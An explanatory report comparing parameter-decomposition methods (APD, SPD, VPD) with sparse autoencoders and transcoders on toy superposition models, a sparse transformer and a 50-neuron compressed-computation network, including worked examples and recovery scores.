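# Parameter components and sparse dictionary features compared on the same models

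## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison difficult?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by breaking the network into parts. A person should be able to study each part separately, and an account of all the parts should add up to an account of the network. Two families of methods now provide such parts. Dictionary methods, which are older and more widely used, find recurring patterns in the numbers that pass through a network while it processes an input. Parameter decomposition, which dates from January 2025, splits up the weights that the network stores. During 2025 and 2026, researchers applied both to the same networks, ranging from toy models with known answers to language models with billions of parameters. These comparisons produced no simple ranking, mainly because the two families produce different kinds of object and train them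 towards different goals.

### Weights, activations and superposition

A network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a vector of activations $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and applies a nonlinearity to the result, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares activations to the runtime variables of a program and weights to its source code.

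Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers, work on one token at a time. In an MLP, a first matrix expands the vector, a nonlinearity acts on each entry of the expanded vector, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the original size. The entries of the expanded vector are the layer's neurons. The running example in this report is a small transformer from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), who trained it and then decomposed it by both kinds of method. It has four layers, 67 million parameters, a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP.

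A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, even though neurons look like a model's natural parts. The usual explanation is superposition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model spreading each concept across many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Similarly, a flat sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular directions, but five arrows can fan out from its centre. If each arrow represents a concept and only one of the five concepts tends to occur at a time, the overlap between arrows does little harm. To recover all five arrows, a method must be able to find more directions than the space has dimensions. Both families of methods can do this, in different ways.

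### Dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, its dictionary. Each direction, together with the number that says how strongly it is present, is one dictionary feature. In the variant that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses, the formula is

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big).$$

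The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Older versions penalize the size of $z$ instead of fixing $k$. Because a sparse autoencoder's input and output are at the same place in the model, it describes what the activations there contain, but not how the model computed them.

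A transcoder has nearly the same architecture and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and must predict the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and train it to bring $\text{TC}(x)$ close to $\text{MLP}(x)$ while a penalty keeps most features silent. Every feature owns two vectors. The dot product of its encoder vector with $x$ decides how active the feature is, and the transcoder then adds the feature's decoder vector to the output in that proportion. Dictionaries can be very wide: the transcoders for the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

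A per-layer transcoder reconstructs the output of one MLP. In the cross-layer version of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature has a single encoder vector at its own layer and a separate decoder vector for each layer from its own onward, so the reconstruction of layer $\ell$ sums contributions from features at layers 1 to $\ell$. If several successive layers strengthen the same concept, a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once, whereas per-layer transcoders would represent it again at each layer.

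### Parameter subcomponents

Parameter decomposition starts from a weight matrix and writes it as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each term, called a parameter subcomponent in the literature, is a rank-one matrix formed by multiplying one output direction $U_c$ and one input direction $V_c$. It computes a single number for how much of $V_c$ is present in an activation vector $x$, then adds that multiple of $U_c$ to the layer's output. The number of terms $C$ may exceed the number of rows and columns in $W$, which allows for superposition.

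A matrix can be written as a sum of components in infinitely many ways, so the formula alone does not determine which sum to use. The two-by-two identity matrix, for example, splits equally well along the horizontal and vertical axes or along the two diagonals. Choosing the split that matches what the network does requires a further criterion.

A subcomponent and a transcoder feature can be described in the same way. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a subcomponent by the direction it reads, a gate that determines when it is in use, and the direction it writes. A transcoder fits this scheme because its encoder vector gives the direction it reads and its decoder vector the direction it writes, so the paper counts it as a special case of parameter decomposition. This is fair as a point about the algebra, but the two methods still differ in practice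 in what the parts must add up to and what happens to the nonlinearity.

A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, both matrices and the nonlinearity between them. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct connection between two transcoder features in different layers is the earlier feature's activation times a dot product of their vectors. The dot product is the same for every input, so one can say something general about how the features connect without averaging over examples. But the transcoder is a different network from the layer it imitates, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original.

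Subcomponents leave the original nonlinearity in place. Keeping some and dropping others still gives a setting of the same network's weights, with the same neurons between the same two matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as the main reason to trust the method, since researchers do not have to guess in advance what form the computation takes. But the neurons still have to be explained. Many subcomponents of the first matrix can feed the same neuron, and its output depends on all of them together. The circuits in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them.

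### What a good decomposition of the weights must satisfy

To choose among the endless possible sums, Bushnaq and colleagues set four aims:

- The components add up to the model's weights.
- The model needs only a few of them on any one input.
- On that input one can remove the unneeded ones in any combination, wholly or partly, and the output stays the same.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves as little computational machinery as possible.

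Goodfire's *Paper Summary* illustrates the second and third aims with a simple example. Part of a model's weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France. Removing that part should make no difference on a prompt that has nothing to do with France.

The first aim holds by construction. The learned subcomponents never reproduce $W$ exactly, so the method adds a delta component, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$, to make up the difference. Training pushes this component towards zero, and the method always treats it as unneeded.

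For the second and third aims the method requires a way to say which subcomponents an input needs. A second network, the causal importance function, supplies it. For every subcomponent and every token it outputs a number $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output on that token, and a value of 0 means that one can remove it freely. Nobody has labels for this. The causal importance function learns from what happens when the subcomponents are scaled by a mask

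$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

and the model runs on the masked matrix $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^{\top}$. The mask can therefore lie anywhere from $g$ to 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays at full strength. One with $g = 0$ may be absent, present, or anything between. With $g = 0.3$ and $r = 0.5$, the mask is 0.65. The ideal is that the model's output stays the same for every possible choice of $r$, across all subcomponents at once.

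$g$ sets a minimum strength for each part rather than switching unneeded parts off. A part may be present at any strength above that minimum, and the model has to work regardless. This requirement rules out decompositions that merely memorise their training inputs. The usual training of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has no comparable requirement, because it tests only one configuration per input, in which inactive features contribute exactly zero.

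### Three versions of parameter decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component is as large as the whole network, with an entry for every weight. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter on an input, keeps the top $k$, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. Memory use grows quickly, and the researcher must choose $k$ in advance, although nobody knows the right value for a real model.

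Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both obstacles. It replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents, and the gradient estimates with the learned causal importances described above. It also drew the value of $r$ at random during training. Each subcomponent had its own small importance network, which received only that subcomponent's response to the input.

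VPD, the adversarial version of April 2026, keeps the random masks and adds an opponent, an optimiser that searches for the values of $r$ that damage the output most. It also swaps the many tiny importance networks for one eight-layer transformer that receives the activations in front of all the decomposed matrices. The training loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\text{delta}}.$$

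The adversarial and stochastic terms measure how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's, the first under the worst masks the search finds and the second under random masks. The importance term sums the values of $g$, each raised to a power, so minimizing it limits how much is marked as important. The delta term keeps the leftover small.

The frequency term serves the fourth aim, simplicity. A rank-one matrix is simple, but it can still carry two unrelated mechanisms if they never occur on the same token. Splitting it in two would not lower the importance term, because one half or the other would be important whenever the whole was. The frequency term therefore grows slightly faster than in proportion to use, so the penalty for a subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens is larger than the combined penalty for two that each matter on a quarter. Bushnaq and colleagues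 report signs of subcomponents carrying unrelated mechanisms in some of their decompositions, and they do not claim that this penalty is the best remedy.

A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may span several, so "component" means a group of subcomponents that together carry out one mechanism. APD learned whole components directly. SPD left the grouping implicit because it is obvious in toy models with known answers. VPD includes an explicit clustering procedure, but the VPD paper seldom uses it because single subcomponents were usually interpretable. Most published comparisons are therefore between one dictionary feature and one subcomponent, which may not be the same size.

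Both families also assume sparsity, meaning that a given token involves only a small share of the parts. A reader questioned this assumption in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced VPD. The reader guessed that the circuits most worth understanding are useful on many tokens, and that a method that penalises frequent use may handle those circuits badly. The worry also applies to dictionaries, so it doesn't favour either side, but it means that the two could agree with each other while both missing the same circuits.

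### Four yardsticks

The most direct test of a decomposition is whether it recovers known mechanisms. Researchers build or train a small network whose workings they already know, decompose it, and check whether the right parts come out. Only this test can catch a decomposition that reproduces the network's outputs perfectly but gets the internal computation wrong. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a LessWrong post, used a two-layer network with weights set by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. The post then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Given enough pressure towards sparsity, the transcoder reconstructed every output perfectly but never activated any second-layer features, because it had replaced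 the two-step calculation with a lookup table from inputs to answers.

How much this matters is debatable. One commenter cared about the wrong wiring only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two circuits can give the same answer on every input but compute it differently, as two schoolbook methods of multiplication do. The reply seems right for anyone who wants to know how a model reached its answer.

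This test has limited scope. The true mechanisms in a toy network are known because someone designed the task around a particular idea of what a mechanism is, and several of the toy networks in this literature come from the inventors of parameter decomposition. Success on them shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold. It is unclear whether a language model has one correct set of parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues themselves suspect that many different decompositions may be equally faithful.

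A unit is interpretable if a person, or a language model standing in for one, can see what its activating examples have in common. Dunefsky and colleagues checked this by hand for 50 transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Larger studies use intruder detection, in which a judge sees several texts that activate a unit and one that does not, and must pick out the odd one. With five texts, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A high score means that the unit activates on a coherent set of texts, but it does not measure what the unit then does. Cao and colleagues make this objection and add a second test, in which a judge compares the texts that activate a component with those that activate the feature it most affects downstream. Studies can also define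 "activates" differently. For a subcomponent, it can mean a causal importance above some threshold or a strong response to the input, and these can differ because later layers may cancel a strong response.

Faithfulness under ablation covers a range of tests. The mildest replaces part of the model with its decomposition and measures the increase in cross-entropy, or how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Researchers report this alongside L0, the average number of units active per token, because almost any method reconstructs well if it can use enough units. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a faithful decomposition, and the XOR network shows why it isn't sufficient. Stricter tests remove or weaken units that the method marks as unneeded, either at random or in a way chosen to do damage. The results are hard to compare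 across methods because switching off a subcomponent changes the original network, whereas switching off a transcoder feature changes the transcoder that stands in for part of it. The methods also have different training targets. VPD is trained on the model's final output and an ordinary transcoder on its layer's output, so a test at either place will tend to favor the method trained there.

The last measure is how much computing time, memory, training text and human tuning a method needs. This shows whether the method is practical. It isn't evidence of quality, but it affects how far the other three measures can be trusted, because a method may score better only because it had more training or more careful tuning. In the comparison on the 67-million-parameter model, VPD was trained on about 13 billion tokens of text and the transcoders on 500 million.

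### Counting the active units

L0, the number of parts a decomposition uses, is difficult to compare because it depends on what counts as one part. It otherwise seems the safest measure, since it is a simple count and, if two decompositions reproduce a model equally well, the one that uses fewer parts gives the shorter explanation.

The third of the four MLP layers in the running example has a 768-number input and output and 3,072 neurons. Suppose that on some token a per-layer transcoder has 20 active features there, a cross-layer transcoder has 16 active features at every layer, and 12 subcomponents are active in each of the layer's two matrices. These counts are invented, but the vector lengths are those of the real model. Bushnaq and colleagues used three ways of counting, which would give the following results.

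| What one counts | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | Subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per module | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Active units per layer output | 20 | 48 | 24 |
| Active parameters behind that output | 30,720 | 73,728 | 92,160 |

The first row counts the features active at layer 3, or the subcomponents active in one of its matrices, and the subcomponent count is the lowest. But the layer's output depends on both matrices, which together have 24 active subcomponents. For the cross-layer transcoder, the output depends on 48 active features, 16 from each of layers 1, 2 and 3, because features from earlier layers also write to layer 3. When everything that contributes to the layer's output is counted, the per-layer transcoder has the lowest count.

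The third row accounts for the size of each unit. A per-layer feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 numbers each, for a total of 1,536. A subcomponent of either matrix has one vector of 768 numbers and one of 3,072, for a total of 3,840. The subcomponents rank first by the simplest count but last by this one. That ranking depends on which decoders are counted for the cross-layer features. The table counts each feature's encoder and only the decoder that writes to layer 3. Counting all the decoders raises the total to 147,456, which puts the cross-layer transcoder last instead.

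These three counts measure how many components or features there are to look at in one place, how many contribute to a result, and how much information it takes to write them down. None of them is the single correct measure, so a ranking that holds on all three is more convincing than one that holds on only one. Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD's lead over transcoders with standard training held on all three.

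The table leaves out some of the complexity of these methods. The subcomponents work through the layer's original neurons, which none of the counts include, although a full explanation would have to. A transcoder has no such uncounted part, since it computes only through its features. For cross-layer transcoders, the omission is different. As the LessWrong post points out, once a feature is active, further decoder vectors add little or nothing to the sparsity penalty, so training favours early features that write to many later layers over new features in those layers. The same pressure produced the lookup table in the XOR network, which had fewer active units but was the wrong circuit. A comparison by active units alone would have scored that result as a success.

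## Do both methods find the known features in a toy model of superposition?

Dictionary methods and parameter decompositions have each recovered the known features of a small network that shows superposition, but in separate studies that used different network sizes and scores. No published study seems to have run both on the same trained network under one protocol. However, the network is small enough to work out by hand where their results agree and differ.

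### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the network to see whether a model can store more features than it has dimensions. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter hidden vector $h$ and then tries to restore it:

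$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden space. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network keeps only the two most important features when features are often active. If they are rarely active enough, it can keep all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. The negative bias $b$ and the ReLU together remove the small false signals caused by overlap between these directions.

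The APD and SPD papers used this five-feature model and a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Each feature is active 5% of the time in both models, so about 90% of non-empty inputs to the smaller model contain exactly one active feature. Inputs to the larger model contain two on average, so features are active together much more often.

Braun and colleagues define the correct decomposition as one matrix per feature, $Z^{(c)} = W_c e_c^{\top}$, where $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. This is $W$ with every column except column $c$ set to zero. These matrices add up to $W$, each has rank one, and only those for active features contribute to the output on a given input. The bias is not split and counts as one component that is always active.

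### What APD and SPD recovered

Both papers report two scores. The direction score is the average cosine between each column of $W$ and the corresponding column of the component that most closely matches its direction. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical. This score comes from earlier dictionary research, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). The length score is the length of the matching column divided by the length of the column of $W$.

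| Network | Method | Direction score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 ± 0.000 | 0.893 ± 0.004 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.993 ± 0.002 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 ± 0.003 | 0.935 ± 0.001 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.010 ± 0.007 |

APD found the directions but made the components about 7 to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect this comes from a conflict between two training terms, one that rewards matching the network's output and one that penalizes large components. SPD has no penalty on size, and its components are within about 1% of the true length. APD was also harder to train. Braun and colleagues call it "very brittle" on the five-feature network, where they had to change how they computed attributions to get the result in the table.

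The ± figures are standard deviations, and the score tables do not list the number of seeds (training runs with different random starts). Bushnaq and colleagues state that the SPD result is robust to the training seed.

Perfect scores alone don't prove that a method has decomposed the network. A method that returned the whole of $W$ as a single component would also score exactly 1 on both measures, because every column would match itself. The papers' plots of the individual components rule this out. SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the five-feature network, and after training five had a noticeable size, each holding one column. A single SPD subcomponent couldn't match every column of $W$ anyway, because it is a rank-one matrix, so its columns all lie along one line.

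*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) applied a different parameter-space method to a five-feature network. The method's five rank-one parts left a reconstruction error of 19%, which the paper links to interference between features that are active together.

### The pentagon by hand

In an idealized version of the model, the five columns have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, and every output bias is $-0.31$. The dot product of neighbouring columns is $\cos 72° = 0.309$, and that of columns two steps apart is $\cos 144° = -0.809$. The values in a trained network will differ a little.

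When feature 1 is active at strength 0.8, $h = 0.8\,W_1$. The second matrix multiplication gives 0.8 for feature 1, 0.247 for each of its two neighbours and $-0.647$ for each of the other two. Adding the bias turns these into 0.49, $-0.063$ and $-0.957$, so only feature 1 remains after the ReLU. Its value has dropped from 0.8 to 0.49 because the bias that filters out the neighbours also lowers feature 1. A network can recover some of this loss by making all the columns longer.

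Next, scale the subcomponent of each feature by a mask $m_c$ between 0 and 1, both where $W$ writes to the hidden space and where $W^{\top}$ reads from it. For the four absent features, the mask makes no difference to $h$, because it multiplies an input of zero. On the output side, an absent feature gets

$$\hat{x}_c = \text{ReLU}(m_c\, W_c \cdot h - 0.31).$$

For a neighbour the expression inside the brackets is $0.247\,m_c - 0.31$, and for the other two it is $-0.647\,m_c - 0.31$. Both are negative for every allowed mask. Since no output depends on another absent feature's mask, removing or weakening the four subcomponents in any combination leaves the output unchanged. Removing the subcomponent of feature 1 makes the whole output zero, so that subcomponent's causal importance is 1.

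A feature can be present in the input without its subcomponent being causally important. If feature 1 is active at only 0.2, the bias cancels it, and its subcomponent becomes as removable as the rest.

A sparse autoencoder would receive only $h$, which lies on one of five rays from the origin when the input has one active feature. Suppose the autoencoder has five latents whose encoder and decoder directions are the five columns of $W$, and each latent outputs its dot product with $h$ only if this exceeds 0.31. In the example, the dot product is 0.8 for latent 1 and 0.247 for its neighbours, so only latent 1 is active, and $0.8\,W_1$ reproduces $h$ exactly. TopK with $k = 1$ has the same effect. Any autoencoder that reconstructs all these points with one active latent each must have a latent along every ray. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of $-0.31$ would also find the right directions, but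 latent 1 would output 0.49 instead of 0.8.

### What each answer leaves out

The subcomponent for feature 1 shows that the first entry of the input writes to direction $W_1$, while the autoencoder's latent gives only the direction. But the subcomponents do not explain why the five overlapping directions don't disturb one another. The bias and the ReLU filter out the interference, and neither is part of the decomposition. The autoencoder's threshold filters interference in a similar way, but it is not part of the network.

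The methods differ more on inputs with two active features. If features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength, then $h = W_1 + W_3$, which in a regular pentagon equals $0.618\,W_2$. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.618 would produce the same hidden vector, so an autoencoder that sees only $h$ will report feature 2. The network's output is wrong in the same way, with 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for everything else. A parameter decomposition has to keep the subcomponents of all three features to reproduce that output, since features 1 and 3 write the vector and feature 2 reads it. Both results are correct, because the autoencoder describes the hidden vector while the decomposition describes the parameters used to compute the output from the input.

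This also makes the SPD scores hard to compare with any autoencoder score. When SPD decomposes $W$, it works with inputs in which the features are still separate, whereas an autoencoder on the hidden layer has to separate features that $W$ has already mixed. A transcoder that predicts $h$ from $x$ would be a fairer comparison because it would start from the same information as SPD, but nobody seems to have published one for this network.

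In a variant from the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues placed an identity matrix between $W$ and $W^{\top}$. SPD again recovered one subcomponent per feature for $W$, with direction scores of 1.000. For the identity matrix in the small network, it found only two subcomponents, matching the number of hidden dimensions. APD failed on this variant. An autoencoder on either side of the identity matrix could still find five features, because five kinds of signal pass through the matrix.

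A commenter on the LessWrong post by Bushnaq and colleagues took this as a serious objection, arguing that for any single weight matrix SPD can find either an exact basis or the entire linear map. In the first matrix, the five features have five input dimensions to themselves, so a basis exists. In the identity matrix, five features share two dimensions, and SPD returns the whole map. The commenter describes these results accurately, but whether they count against the method depends on what one wants to know. "It copies everything" correctly describes what an identity matrix does, but it is a poor description of the information passing through, and a researcher who wanted to know that would need a dictionary.

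Bushnaq and colleagues use the example to criticize dictionaries. They argue that a transcoder trained on such a matrix could keep lowering its loss by learning ever narrower features as its dictionary grew, so the number of features would reflect the researcher's choice of dictionary size. They didn't train a transcoder to show this. The two subcomponents already add up to the matrix, so with extra ones the total would no longer equal it.

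### Sparse autoencoders trained on the toy model

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives the most direct test of dictionaries. It trained sparse autoencoders on a network with 32 features and 8 hidden dimensions. Each feature was again active 5% of the time, but some were more important than others, and the network dropped the ten least important, leaving 22 to find. The autoencoders had 128 latents and were trained with three seeds per setting. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign.

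| Active latents allowed ($k$) | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |

Recovery was perfect in all three seeds with the strictest limit on active latents. As the limit loosened, recovery got worse, while reconstruction improved by a factor of more than 30. Selecting for the lowest error would therefore have given the autoencoder with the fewest true features. The older kind of autoencoder, which penalizes the size of its activations, also did best at its sparsest setting but recovered only 77% of the features.

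Geometry explains part of the pattern. Eight latents can build any vector in an eight-dimensional space if the dictionary is suitable. An autoencoder that may use nine or thirteen can therefore reconstruct well with many different dictionaries, and nothing forces it to learn the true features. However, the lowest figure, at $k = 13$, is unreliable. When Bal retrained the autoencoders with fully deterministic code, 18 of the 22 features passed the same threshold at $k = 13$, and all 22 still passed at $k = 4$.

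Even that result needs a small correction. Bal switched on one feature at a time and checked whether its matching latent responded. For two of the 22 features, it never did in 500 tries, although the cosines were above 0.999. Each of these two features pointed in the opposite direction from another feature. Because the score ignored signs, a single latent counted as a match for both features in the pair, but it responded to only one of them. The direction score in the APD and SPD papers keeps the sign, so it does not have this flaw.

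Larger dictionaries also have room for combinations of features. In the pentagon, when neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, their sum has length 1.618 and points midway between them. Representing it with the two true latents takes two active units with a total activation of 2, while a latent aimed at the midpoint needs only one active unit with an activation of 1.618. The combined latent is therefore sparser by every usual measure. In a dictionary of five latents it would have to replace a true feature, but a dictionary of six or more can hold it alongside all five. If the two features always occurred together, even a small dictionary would do better to learn the pair, and the data would contain no evidence that they were separate features. In a parameter decomposition, a matrix for the pair would have to take weight away from the matrices for features 1 and 2,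 because all the matrices must sum to $W$.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders on the same kind of network to estimate how many features it was storing. Their measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. This supports using dictionaries to count features, but a dictionary could give the correct count even if its feature directions were wrong.

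### A language model with known parts

Toy data leave open how the methods would do on real text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model with a known answer for this purpose. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and its training text was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active may pass anything on:

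$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron. Each neuron's key is its row of $V_{\text{in}}$, and its value is its column of $V_{\text{out}}$.

This is a known answer only if single neurons are meaningful parts, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they are. A language model described what activates each of 100 neurons, then used each description to sort unseen texts into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts equally well and 50% for guessing.

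They then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the third of the five MLPs, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, as in the layer itself. Averaged over three seeds, the transcoder's output vectors had a direction score of 0.709 against the true values, while the autoencoder's decoder vectors scored 0.464. Random vectors would score about 0.24 with 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.9% of the output's variance compared with 3.6% for the autoencoder. The transcoder recovered the keys less well than the values, with a score of 0.564.

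The autoencoder's weak result is surprising because the layer meets its assumptions. Every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, which the autoencoder could in principle have learned. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to an extra constraint on the transcoder. An autoencoder only has to find a set of directions that rebuilds the outputs, while a transcoder must also predict from the input when each direction will appear, which rules out many such sets.

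A simpler explanation is that the transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates. But the transcoder still scored higher in tests with 4 and 16 active latents and with two other sparsity rules, at 0.559 to 0.720 against 0.365 to 0.469. An exact match of form is therefore an unlikely cause, though all these transcoders still share the layer's basic structure of an input matrix, a few active units and an output matrix. A transcoder has no such advantage on an ordinary MLP, where thousands of neurons are active at once.

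A score of 0.709 also falls short of recovery. The transcoder could have copied the layer exactly, but it learned noticeably different vectors even though its error was below 1%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found in toy experiments that other networks trained to imitate a teacher also reproduced the teacher's features inexactly.

Korznikov and colleagues did not test parameter decomposition, and nobody else seems to have published a decomposition of this model. Its design would suit one. If $V_{\text{out}}$ is split into one rank-one matrix per neuron, the matrices of the inactive neurons multiply zeros, as with the absent features in the pentagon. If $V_{\text{in}}$ is split in the same way, weakening an inactive neuron's part can only lower that neuron's activation, so the neuron stays outside the top eight. The neurons therefore pass the ablation requirement exactly,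 with eight subcomponents per matrix in use on each token. It is unknown whether SPD or VPD would find this solution in training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that demonstrations of parameter decomposition are still smaller than those of activation dictionaries.

Korznikov and colleagues have already built a harder version of the test by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller MLP mixes signals from roughly 150 of the original neurons, so the known features are in superposition, and neither family of methods could succeed just by copying the neurons.

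## What do they find when 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

APD and SPD both split this network's input matrix into one part per function, and the papers treat this as recovering known mechanisms. Later work showed that the network doesn't compute the way its designers believed, so the result supports a narrower claim. A newer version of the network seems to have the intended property, but nobody appears to have published a decomposition of it using either kind of method.

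### The network and its task

The toy model of superposition only has to store its inputs and restore them. Braun and colleagues built a second network, the compressed computation model, that has to calculate something as well. It has 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. For every input the network should return

$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i),$$

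which doubles positive values and leaves negative ones unchanged.

A fixed matrix $W_E$ assigns each input a random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. One MLP with 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and adds its result back through $W_{\text{out}}$. The transpose of $W_E$ then maps the stream to 100 outputs. The $x_i$ term can pass directly through the residual stream, so the MLP must compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

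The trained network treated all 100 inputs about equally. With one input set to 1, for example, it returned about 1.6 at the matching output instead of 2. Its average error was lower than that of the naive solution, which gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the naive solution's average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.0833.

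This looked like computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by spreading each function over several neurons. Braun and colleagues called it compressed computation instead, because they suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

### One part per input, and one large block

Both papers compare a decomposition with the network by scoring every pair of a neuron and an input. The score is how strongly the input affects the neuron, multiplied by how strongly the neuron affects the matching output. Each input has a profile of 50 scores, one per neuron, and the component for that input should have the same profile.

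APD started with 130 components because some become permanently inactive during training. It ended with a component for each of the 100 inputs, and these used the same neurons as the network, with somewhat smaller scores. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output for an active input barely changed if its component stayed, but became much worse if its component was removed. Some components also carried part of a second input's computation, however.

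The number of components that APD may use per input caused much of the trouble. At an average of 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components. At an average of 1, it spread out fewer functions, but more components carried two whole functions. Restricting each component to rank one in each matrix largely removed both problems, and SPD has this restriction built in.

Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to find 100 subcomponents in $W_{\text{in}}$, one for each input. The subcomponents' profiles closely match the network's, and switching on a single input makes only its own subcomponent important. This one-to-one match is better evidence than the count, which is weak by itself because the run started with 100 subcomponents and SPD could not have found more.

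The two methods split $W_{\text{out}}$ differently. APD divided it into about 100 parts, one per input. SPD returned 50 subcomponents, many of which are important at once even when only one input is active. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these subcomponents as a single component of rank 50, which is the whole matrix, and attribute APD's result to a poor choice of the number of components.

Splitting $W_{\text{out}}$ by input fails here because of the ablation requirement. If $W_{\text{out}}$ had a separate part for each input, with reading directions $V_1, \dots, V_{100}$, the other 99 parts should be removable when only input 1 is active. Their reading directions must therefore be perpendicular to the neuron activations that input 1 causes. Since the same holds for every other input, each $V_k$ would have to be perpendicular to 99 activation vectors. These normally span all 50 dimensions,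 so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Nothing after $W_{\text{out}}$ removes this kind of interference, as the ReLU after the second matrix did in the pentagon, and $W_{\text{out}}$ behaves like the identity matrix in the earlier test.

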